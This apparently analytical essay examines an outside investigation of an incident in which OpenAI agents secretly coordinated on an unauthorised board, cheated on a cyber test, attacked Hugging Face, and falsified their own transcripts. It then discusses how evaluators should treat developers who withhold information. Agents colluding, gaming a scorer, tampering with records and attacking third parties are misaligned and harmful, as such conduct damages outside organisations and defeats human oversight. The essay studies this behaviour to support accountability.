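The number of such findings that stay private is even harder to estimate. Meta's and Google's cases became public after reporters learned of them from other sources, so developers or evaluators have probably kept some others to themselves. A developer that has announced nothing may have had no breach, may never have searched its records, or may have found something and told only the people affected. Outsiders could distinguish these possibilities only if developers published how many runs they searched and how they searched them, even when they found nothing.

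## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, it let three outside researchers examine the records. During a cyber test that month, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised board, largely to find ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

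The researchers knew about the attack before they arrived, unlike an evaluator who comes across one by accident. But they had agreed to particular questions and dates, and they learned things that fell outside both.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, worked for METR under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits, the last of which ended on 16 August. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

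The agreement listed seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and how they worked together. These closely matched questions METR had proposed earlier for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. It had, because agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. The question was fair, though its answer also moves some of the blame from the models to the test.

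OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, and the end date because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The records supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), a short summary with the same title as the report, gives the period OpenAI defined as only 7 to 13 July.

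### How the evidence grew

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit. It initially gave the researchers about 80 transcripts it had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million board entries. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

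On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of records, but said they were willing to go ahead without it if the report clearly described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the additional records because assembling them would have taken substantial time. It invited the investigators to come back with questions about how it had selected the existing transcripts.

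During the second visit, the researchers tested how complete the transcripts were. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find who wrote only three of those. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

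The second draft described this problem, and OpenAI responded by inviting the researchers back again and giving them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had simply searched for any agent that had touched the board during the test. When the researchers repeated their check, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and matched six more to an agent in the set. They estimate that their final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covers slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

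Other evaluators could copy this check, because it tests a developer's selection of records against a second source. It was limited here because OpenAI also supplied the second source and the agents sometimes communicated through other channels. Wijk and colleagues think those channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

The extra records changed the researchers' findings as well as their confidence in them. They learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report published after the first visit would have missed this, even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

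### OpenAI's control over the text

OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It reviewed several drafts, and the two sides tried to agree on wording to tell readers where something was missing.

The report opens with a redaction statement almost identical to the one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. It says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Like METR's, this assurance covers only material important to the conclusions, which here answer only the seven questions.

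The private version of the report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' raw chain of thought. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, citing intellectual property. The researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. In one case they were too unsure what an agent had meant to paraphrase it, so readers learn only that the agent seemed uncertain whether its falsified output would fool the scorer.

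OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and figures such as how much computing power the agents could use. Some of these redactions make the report's estimates harder to check. For example, the researchers first calculated that system resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity after they found the board. They then settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons for thinking the first figure too high. Readers have to take the lower figure on trust, though the difference hardly affects the main findings.

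Apart from the redactions, OpenAI's feedback also led the researchers to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had said that OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation changed neither the conclusions nor the tone, so the Hugging Face report was less independent in this respect. Because OpenAI has not released the earlier drafts, outsiders cannot tell whether the edits made the report clearer or gentler.

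OpenAI published its own account on the same day, 26 August, and drew partly on the researchers' work. The researchers did not see that account beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside the scope of their investigation. The two reports therefore do not count as independent confirmation of each other.

### What the researchers could not examine

Wijk and colleagues list many subjects that the agreement left out:

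- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the agents had compromised its systems;
- OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident;
- whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

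The outside investigators also could not run the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. Most or all of the other agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had helped attack another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again if it had a solvable task or a clear way to report a problem to a human.

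### What they noticed outside the agreed scope

Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This suggested a wider pattern, a subject excluded from the investigation, and the investigators reported it in a footnote without pursuing it. OpenAI had by then described similar activity during training in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, so the general fact was no longer secret.

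One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed requests from strangers on the board. The report includes this suggestion and states that investigating it was out of scope. This was a reasonable way to handle an unverified lead, because other investigators can follow it up and readers can see that it is untested.

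The investigators also requested and received the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator access, on 26 June. It showed agents already using a message board that day. The transcript was from within the agreed dates but before the test that led to the attack. It was the only one they saw from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped the system that held the earlier board. OpenAI assured them that they were not missing any critical steps in between.

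Some of their data ran past 13 July. They cut it from their graphs because later activity was out of scope.

The investigators disclosed the least about other organisations. When they described how OpenAI had selected the first transcripts, they left out some search terms because these named outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident. This protects those services from unwanted attention and possibly from further attacks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. None of the seven questions covered who had warned the owners, or when.

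The questions also did not cover how long OpenAI took to recognise its part in the attack. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and that discovery, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. This delay may matter more to an affected third party than the agents' reasoning does.

### How far the records can be trusted

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so many wanted to change the transcripts. The researchers found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, that an agent had falsified the record.

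Every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test of the technique within a much longer transcript, so the 7% figure does not mean that 7% of the record is false. But it probably underestimates how many agents tampered, because the automated search missed several cases the researchers already knew about. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering, and earlier searches with looser criteria put that figure at around 50%.

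The researchers looked for subtler falsification and found none. They argue that tampering good enough to erase its own traces is far more sophisticated than these tests, and that if agents had progressed that far, some middling attempts would have turned up. The argument is fairly persuasive because so many agents shared their methods openly on the board. It is weaker if the search tools were bad at noticing middling attempts, and the researchers concede that some tampering might be impossible to detect from a transcript.

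OpenAI said it copied the board's contents on 20 July. By 19 July, according to its Black Hat talk, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them, so they could probably have altered or deleted messages before the copy. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the agents had little reason to do it and failed when the researchers saw them try. But the researchers had no transcripts from those later days and could not check. The end date of 13 July therefore excluded an event that could have changed the evidence about earlier days.

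### Relying on a model that took part

Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The three researchers could not read 1,300 of them in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers also used. These agents wrote well over 1,000 pages. The researchers ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, including searches for deception and for attempts to warn humans. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches, which covered large joint projects, team structures and evasion of security checks.

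The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to side with the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face project under an innocent-looking description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

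Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have detected it. Cotra told Axios much the same in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, which also quotes Greenblatt's half-joking name for the investigation, a "slop-vestigation". The problem can be serious even without deliberate deception, because a tool that is merely too charitable will pass over some of the worst behaviour and choose milder examples for the humans to read.

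Any sympathy the analysis model had for the agents would affect some findings much more than others. It would not change the number of messages on the board, but it could affect the finding that agents rarely reasoned about evading human detection. That finding relies on GPT-5.6 Sol recognising such reasoning in other agents, many of which were closely related models or copies of itself. Repeating the search with an unrelated model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might reasonably refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could run an openly available model on its own machines.

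### Whether the investigation was independent

Some readers argue that nobody, however capable and honest, can conduct an independent investigation on these terms. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed on the questions and could remove what it did not want published. It can also tell the public that outsiders investigated the incident, and it can decline to invite METR next time. One critic called for investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American plane crash investigations, and for the law to require this if necessary.

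Another critic complained that the transcripts could not show how the behaviour began, because the agents had started coordinating before the period the researchers mainly studied. The critic thought the researchers should have asked OpenAI to include the earlier records and, if it refused, publicly withdrawn from the investigation or at least highlighted the gap.

The researchers think involving outsiders early is very valuable and consider the arrangement a strong precedent. They add that OpenAI staff answered questions openly and provided more data on request. They stand by their substantive claims but admit that two concerns affected judgement calls during the report's drafting, editing and redaction. They wanted to keep METR's good relations with developers, as it had with its *Frontier Risk Report*, and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate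 future incidents.

The critics are right that this falls well short of what "independent investigation" means in aviation. A company under investigation should not be able to edit the result or decide which days the investigation covers. The researchers were open about their incentives, which helps readers judge the report, but they still had those incentives.

The investigation still produced useful findings, and OpenAI allowed them to be published even though it had little reason to want them public. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had first said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The researchers found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. They also reported that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. They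 searched for agents that had considered alerting a human and found only three to six, none of which did.

Withdrawing would have made the critics' point more forcefully, but it would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The researchers did better by stating the gaps in each draft, because OpenAI filled some of them before publication. This gave the researchers some influence over how much data they received, but the restrictions on subject matter stayed in place. The report is therefore much better evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July than about how serious or widespread OpenAI's problem was.

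### What a full inquiry would need

METR published its own proposal for such investigations shortly before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the proposal says developers should keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Outside researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators should establish what happened, find what in training caused the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. METR asks for much more access than its researchers received.

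| Access METR asks for | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, but no access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
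| Automated searches of training data, for example for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| Ideally, ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Outside the agreed questions |

The last two kinds of access matter most for finding causes. A transcript can show that an agent followed orders from another agent, but not whether its training to collaborate caused this. To find out, someone would have to search the training records for similar episodes, then perhaps train a comparable model without the suspected material and see whether it behaved differently. Retraining is expensive, and a developer will guard its training data more closely than almost anything else it owns.

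Running the models would be easier and could still reveal a lot. Anthropic reran its own research model and learned that the model's decision to stop an attack was unreliable. Outside researchers could do something similar with OpenAI's model on a sealed system, under supervision and without taking a copy.

METR acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could supply basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits this narrower first stage reasonably well. Six days was too short to explain the incident, but investigators were able to correct an early account of the agents' motives within about six weeks of the attack. The risk is that a developer treats the short investigation as a full inquiry, especially if its main findings satisfy reporters and customers.

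After its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had already called for clearer standards on what developers should disclose to assessors and the public. One such standard could let investigators look beyond the agreed dates whenever a later event might have altered the records they are using. At OpenAI, it would have let them examine the days up to 20 July, when the company copied the message board. A second could require the developer to tell investigators about any other organisation whose systems the agents had entered, so they could confirm that someone had warned it, even if they could not publish its name.

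## Whether withholding information counts as evidence against a developer

OpenAI chose the dates that the Hugging Face investigators could examine and removed parts of their report before publication. The gaps could hide something worse than the report describes, but a company with nothing to hide might have set the same limits to protect its trade secrets or save its engineers' time. How suspicious a reader should be depends mostly on how often innocent companies withhold the same kind of information.

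### The arithmetic of a refusal

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a serious safety problem, and the developer refuses the evaluator's request for the logs of internal use. Suppose also that developers with a serious problem refuse such requests 60% of the time, and developers without one refuse 30% of the time.

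Out of 1,000 developers like this one, 100 would have a problem, and 60 of those would refuse. Of the 900 without a problem, 270 would also refuse. So 60 of the 330 refusals, or about 18%, would come from developers with a problem. The refusal nearly doubles the probability of a problem, from 10% to about 18%, but the developer still probably doesn't have one.

If innocent developers refuse only 5% of the time, 45 of the 900 refuse. Developers with a problem then account for 60 of the 105 refusals, or about 57%.

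The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the refusal is if there is a problem than if there is none. It is 2 in the first case and 12 in the second. The evaluator's initial odds of a problem were 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio gives 2 to 9 in the first case and 12 to 9 in the second, which correspond to the same 18% and 57%.

How likely a guilty developer would be to refuse matters less than it seems, though people who suspect a cover-up tend to ask about it. Suppose 10% of developers have a problem and 30% of innocent developers refuse. Even if every developer with a problem also refused, a refusal would raise the probability of a problem only to about 27%.

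If a refusal counts against a developer, agreeing has to count slightly in its favour. In the first case, agreeing to hand over the logs lowers the probability from 10% to about 6% before the evaluator has read any of them.

Nobody seems to have measured these rates for AI developers, so an evaluator has to estimate them. It can ask whether the developer has given the same material to someone else, whether competitors provide it, and whether the stated reason would apply equally to records the developer has already shared. For example, four companies gave METR the raw chain of thought of their most capable internal models in early 2026. Refusing to show it to a similar evaluator now looks a little worse than before, although those four volunteered and may not be typical.

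Evaluators can easily overcount repeated refusals. Two independent refusals with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the probability from 10% to about 31%. But if the developer's lawyers forbid sharing any internal logs, the second refusal follows from the same policy as the first, so the probability stays at about 18%, where the first refusal put it, however many logs the evaluator asks for.

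### The unravelling argument

Some economic theory implies that innocent companies should hardly ever stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free, but cannot fake a better one. Customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. They assume that a silent developer has the average score of all the silent developers. Every developer wants to appear as safe as possible to customers.

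| Step | Scores of silent developers | What customers assume | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 80 and 100 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 20, 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The best developers disclose first, which lowers the average among those still silent, so the next best have a reason to disclose too. Eventually only the worst developer is silent, and customers correctly assume the worst. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* explains that customers cannot keep a more favourable view of silence, because any developer with information better than they assumed would have an incentive to reveal it.

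The argument fails if disclosure hurts the developer enough. Robert Verrecchia showed this in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), where a manager who publishes information also helps competitors. Suppose that proving a score exposes a trade secret, which hurts a developer as much as losing 25 points. At first customers assume a silent developer scores 60, so only the developer with 100 gains by disclosing. The average of the others falls to 50, and the developer with 80 discloses too, since 80 minus 25 is still more than 50. Customers now assume 40. The developer with 60 would end up with 35 by disclosing, so it stays silent and the process stops. Customers then underrate this developer by 20 points, even though its score is average.

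It also fails if customers cannot tell whether a developer has the information, a case Ronald Dye analyzed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there are ten developers, two with each score, and only one of each pair has run the test that reveals it. The five untested developers have nothing to disclose, and their average is 60. If the tested developers with 20 and 40 also stay silent, customers cannot distinguish them from the untested ones, and the seven silent developers average about 51. The tested developers with 60 or more disclose because their scores are above that average, while those with 20 and 40 do not. Customers then overrate a developer with 20 by about 31 points.

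In both cases, silence is still evidence against a developer, because silent developers score lower on average than the overall average of 60. But the evidence is much weaker than in the original argument, and the evaluator cannot infer a particular developer's score from it.

Real audiences can also be less sceptical of silence than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news but withheld bad news, so the unravelling was incomplete; in theory, everyone except those with the very worst news should have disclosed. Withholding bad news made some sense, because many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. To be sceptical enough, a receiver has to imagine what the sender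 would have done with each possible piece of information, which is difficult. A developer facing such an audience can benefit from withholding bad news.

Field studies suggest that audiences can also be wrong to treat silence as a bad sign. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018), one study found that top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Another found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to stand out from restaurants rated lower still. A top school may feel that its reputation makes the ranking unnecessary. A leading AI developer might similarly decide that it does not need an outsider's approval, so an evaluator cannot assume that the developers who volunteer information are the safest.

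### Trade secrets, security and legal risk

AI developers can often point to real harm from disclosing information, but the harm depends on who would receive it. Publishing a training method gives it to every competitor. Showing it to one evaluator under a confidentiality agreement is much less risky, and letting the evaluator read it on the developer's premises without taking a copy is less risky still. Trade secrets are therefore a good explanation for not publishing something, but a much weaker one for refusing to show it to anyone.

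Brundage and colleagues point to two arrangements that companies use before mergers. In a "clean room", outsiders analyse sensitive data in an isolated environment. A "clean team" sees confidential information but takes no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. If a developer refuses to share information, the evaluator should offer a similar arrangement before drawing any conclusion. If the developer accepts, the evaluator gets the evidence. If it still refuses, the refusal is stronger evidence against it, because fewer innocent developers would turn down the safer offer. In the earlier example, the share of innocent developers who refuse could fall from 30% to 5%. Some would still refuse, partly because the same evaluators may work for their competitors.

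Security is sometimes a better reason than trade secrecy for withholding information. A detailed account of how a company protects its model's weights would help someone trying to steal them. Other security claims are harder to assess. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI developers disclose, Google lists broad types of training data, such as web documents and code, but withholds further details "for security reasons". This is plausible, because an attacker who knew the exact sources might try to plant harmful text in them, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the list from an evaluator who has promised to keep it confidential.

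Legal restrictions can make a refusal very weak evidence against a developer. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law limits access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. If the law forbids disclosure, developers with and without a problem refuse equally often, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An evaluator can still ask which law applies and whether someone with the right nationality or clearance could look instead. Fear of a lawsuit is different because the developer can still choose to disclose. A company that withholds its list of training data may well be hiding a problem, but that problem may concern copyright and have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

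A developer may fail to provide information because it doesn't have it. For example, a company that cannot say how often its model deceived users in internal tests may never have counted. To distinguish this from a refusal, the evaluator can ask whether a record exists before asking to see it. Falsely denying that the record exists is riskier for the developer than saying nothing, because someone may later discover the lie. A missing record can also be evidence against the developer. If a company claims to monitor all internal use but has no monitoring logs for March, that suggests it did not monitor use that month.

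If evaluators penalise developers only for withholding test results, a developer can avoid the penalty by not running the test, and it would then know less about its own model. Evaluators can reduce the incentive to skip tests by also treating the absence of an important test as a gap.

### Iraq's concealment before 2003

The unravelling argument assumes that a party has one audience and that everyone agrees on what counts as bad news. Iraq before the 2003 invasion is the best-known case where this assumption failed. UN inspectors had been trying since 1991 to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed them, hid documents, and until 1995 denied having made biological weapons. Many governments concluded that it was still hiding weapons.

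After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team, searched the country and found no militarily significant stocks. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had ended its nuclear programme that year. According to the report, Saddam Hussein wanted UN sanctions lifted, which required him to satisfy the inspectors that he had disarmed, but he also wanted to deter Iran by letting it believe that he might still have such weapons.

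This explanation relies heavily on interviews with captured officials and Saddam himself, and historians have since offered additional explanations. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that Iraqi leaders feared punishment for admitting their past deceptions and struggled to get their own officials to cooperate. The secret destruction in 1991 also left Iraq without complete records, which made it hard to prove its innocence when it wanted to.

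The inspectors' suspicion was reasonable at first. When Iraq obstructed them in the early 1990s, it was hiding weapons programmes, so the likelihood ratio was high. The mistake was to keep using the same ratio after Iraq's reasons for obstruction had changed. A US presidential commission found in 2005 that intelligence analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. By that standard, almost anything Iraq did could confirm their suspicion, since they could take both a discovery and an empty building as signs of concealment.

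An AI developer may withhold information because of how investors or customers would react to it, even if it reveals little about safety. Suppose a company refuses to let an evaluator measure its newest model's skill at cyberattacks. The model might be dangerously capable, or it might be much weaker than investors believe. Both are bad news for the company, but only the first is a safety problem. A developer might also refuse to share old records because they show a failure that it fixed a year ago and never announced. It would be concealing something customers might deserve to know, but the concealment would be weak evidence about how safe the current model is.

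The comparison is imperfect, because few developers would gain by making a regulator think their models are more dangerous than they are, and an evaluator's mistake is unlikely to start a war. It still suggests that before evaluators treat a refusal as evidence of a particular problem, they should ask who else would learn the information and what the developer would lose as a result.

### What the accounting standards require

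Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access "without adequate justification". That means concluding that the withheld evidence would have counted against the company. They describe this as consistent with established practice in other fields, such as accounting, and cite the IAASB's *ISA 705 (Revised)*, an international auditing standard, and the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), which applies to audits of companies listed in the US.

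Neither standard requires the auditor to reach an adverse conclusion because evidence is missing. ISA 705 distinguishes between accounts the auditor knows are wrong and accounts the auditor could not check. The auditor must then judge whether the effects are "pervasive", which roughly means that they are spread across the accounts, involve a substantial part of them, or are fundamental to understanding them.

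| Situation | Effects are material but not pervasive | Effects are material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor has enough evidence that the accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for one stated matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts as a whole do not give a fair picture. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion. Under ISA 705, an auditor can give an adverse opinion only after obtaining enough evidence to support it, so a refusal alone can never justify one. These categories are still current, and Ireland's audit regulator, IAASA, kept the same definition of "pervasive" in *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026).

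Under ISA 705, when the company's own managers restrict the audit, the auditor first asks them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor normally tells the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is no other way and the possible effects are limited, the auditor qualifies the opinion. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaims an opinion. Before withdrawing, the auditor must tell the board about any errors already found that would have changed the opinion.

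Under the auditing standard AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. But an auditor who believes, based on the audit, that the accounts depart materially from accounting rules must say so and may not disclaim an opinion instead. This rule would be useful in AI evaluation, where an evaluator who has come across a serious problem might be tempted to write that its access was too limited to reach a conclusion.

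The PCAOB does not let auditors qualify an opinion with the phrase "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit", because it describes the restriction and not its possible effect on the accounts. An AI evaluator following the same rule would write that it could not check whether the developer's monitoring had lapsed between March and May, rather than only that it had "limited access to logs".

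The two standards do not support an adverse inference in the sense used here, but they do support the weaker claim that a refusal should change both the final opinion and the rest of the audit. ISA 705 notes that restrictions imposed by management may affect how the auditor assesses the risk of fraud and whether the auditor continues with the client.

The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), an auditing standard on fraud, will apply to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. An appendix lists circumstances that may indicate fraud, including denied access to records or staff, unusual delays, vague or implausible answers, disabled audit logs, and unwillingness to let the auditor meet the board privately or to provide a written statement the auditor has requested.

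The revision also updates the rules for cases where managers stop an auditor from writing to a third party, such as a bank, to confirm a balance. The auditor must ask for their reasons and look for evidence that the reasons are valid. The auditor then considers what the refusal implies about the risk of error or fraud, and tries other tests. An unreasonable refusal may indicate a fraud risk. This is close to Bayesian reasoning, since the refusal raises the auditor's estimate of the likelihood of fraud, but the opinion still depends on what further investigation finds.

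Courts sometimes draw adverse inferences from missing evidence, but they do so carefully. In US federal civil cases, a judge must find that a party intended to deprive the other side of lost electronic records before telling a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. This requirement rules out most innocent explanations for the loss.

There is still a case for the stronger rule that Brundage and colleagues propose. Listed companies need an auditor's opinion, and the SEC does not normally accept accounts with a disclaimer of opinion, so a company that obstructs its auditor faces serious consequences even if nobody has accused it of wrongdoing. An AI developer that receives a disclaimer can usually release its model anyway, so without some further penalty, refusing access may do it little harm.

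An unexplained refusal to show evidence also weakens the rest of an audit. At the lowest of the four assurance levels, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. If the company will not show the evidence for one important statement, they have less reason to accept its other statements without checking.

But an adverse inference is a poor way to create a penalty, because the evaluator would have to claim something about the model that it does not know. A regulator or a large customer would do better to require an evaluation with enough access, and to treat a disclaimer as a failure to meet that requirement. Brundage and colleagues do include one important protection, a fair process for settling disagreements between auditors and the companies they audit. Someone has to decide whether a justification was adequate, and the evaluator who made the request is not neutral.

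### Scoring a developer that shares little

Buck Shlegeris asks whether evaluators who publish scores should give a developer a bad score for not sharing enough, or make their best guess about how safe it is. If they make their best guess, a developer that is less safe than they would expect is better off saying nothing. If they give bad scores for silence, outsiders can no longer read the scores as estimates of risk, and developers can dismiss the scores more easily.

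Suppose an evaluator scores the security of any developer that withholds its records at 50 out of 100, its best guess. A developer whose true score is 30 would lose 20 points by opening its records, so it keeps them closed. If the evaluator instead gives every developer that withholds its records a 10, that developer gains 20 points by opening them. But a developer whose true score is 80, and which withholds its records to avoid helping thieves, also gets a 10. Its security engineers know the score is wrong and may stop paying attention to the evaluator's other scores.

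AI Lab Watch (2025) was a website that scored AI companies on safety. According to Shlegeris, it initially gave Google a poor rating on security because the company had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind said this made the site seem less credible or useful to them. Their reaction does not prove the rating was wrong, since they had an interest in a better score. But they also had access to evidence that the site lacked, and they are the people the evaluator most wants to persuade.

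Google did not stay behind its competitors. In the July 2025 version of its scorecard, AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 5% for preparing for extreme security threats, compared with 3% for Anthropic and 0% for the other five companies. By then the scorecard also had a separate category for sharing information about risks, in which DeepMind received 13%, Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 32%. The site combined all its categories into one weighted score, which was 21% for DeepMind. Readers could not tell from that score alone how much of it reflected safety and how much reflected openness.

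The dilemma depends partly on how the evaluator makes its best guess. A good guess already reflects that developers with bad results are more likely to stay silent. In the example based on Dye's argument, this lowered the estimate for a silent developer from 60 to about 51. A calibrated score therefore gives developers some reason to disclose, and only a larger penalty would make the score misleading. But when innocent developers often have good reasons to stay silent, the calibrated penalty is small and may not change what developers do.

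A better solution is to publish both an honest estimate of the risk, with a range that widens when evidence is missing, and an access grade that records what the evaluator asked for and what it received. For the secretive developer in the example, the report might give a security estimate of 50, with a likely range of 20 to 80, and the lowest access grade. Its engineers could still disagree with the estimate, but they could not reasonably dispute that the company had refused to provide the logs. A regulator or customer could then require a minimum access grade without asking the evaluator to distort the estimate.

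Stanford CRFM already does something like the second half of this. It marks Google's details about public datasets as "not disclosed" and notes that Google explained why. The entry records only what Google disclosed, so its accuracy doesn't depend on why Google withheld the rest.

Journalists and customers may combine separate grades into a single ranking anyway. A developer could also improve its access grade by handing over thousands of unimportant documents. Evaluators can prevent some of this by fixing a short list of requests in advance and sending the same list to every developer. But Shlegeris points out that making companies easy to compare also discourages them from sharing information. An evaluator that depends on private access may therefore get less of it after publishing a ranking of access grades.

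### How much different kinds of withholding should count

A narrow scope agreed in advance is very weak evidence against a developer. Nearly every developer limits an evaluation in some way, because of cost, deadlines or trade secrets, so a developer with nothing to hide is almost as likely to set a narrow scope as one that is hiding a problem. A limit is stronger evidence if the developer imposes it after the evaluator has asked about a particular subject, or if it excludes one system that a similar evaluation would normally cover. Even an innocent limit restricts what the evaluator can conclude. For example, a report on a model's cyber skills provides no assurance about its knowledge of biology.

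When a developer redacts text, it matters a great deal whether the evaluator has read what was removed. In METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports, METR could see what Anthropic had removed and tell readers whether it mattered. Readers then have little reason to guess at the contents, though they have to trust METR's judgment. Because the evaluator turns private evidence into a conclusion it can share, Shlegeris calls this kind of arrangement "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as a criticism. If the developer also hides the text from the evaluator, the redaction amounts to a refusal to provide the information.

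The stated reason for a redaction can also be evidence. METR found that Anthropic had cited intellectual property as the reason for redacting a passage that was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. One imprecise label is weak evidence against a developer. A developer that regularly gave reasons that did not fit the redacted text would deserve more suspicion, because an evaluator could no longer rely on its other explanations.

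Delay is usually hard to interpret, because engineers are busy before a release and someone may have to collect records from several systems and remove users' personal data. A delay of a few days is therefore almost no evidence against the developer. A delay that lasts until after the release is more serious, since the developer gets the benefit of the launch before anyone can object. The evaluator should also ask whether anyone could have changed or deleted the records in the meantime. To guard against this, it can ask the developer to preserve a copy on the day of the request. Doing so takes little effort and reveals nothing, so few innocent developers would have a reason to refuse.

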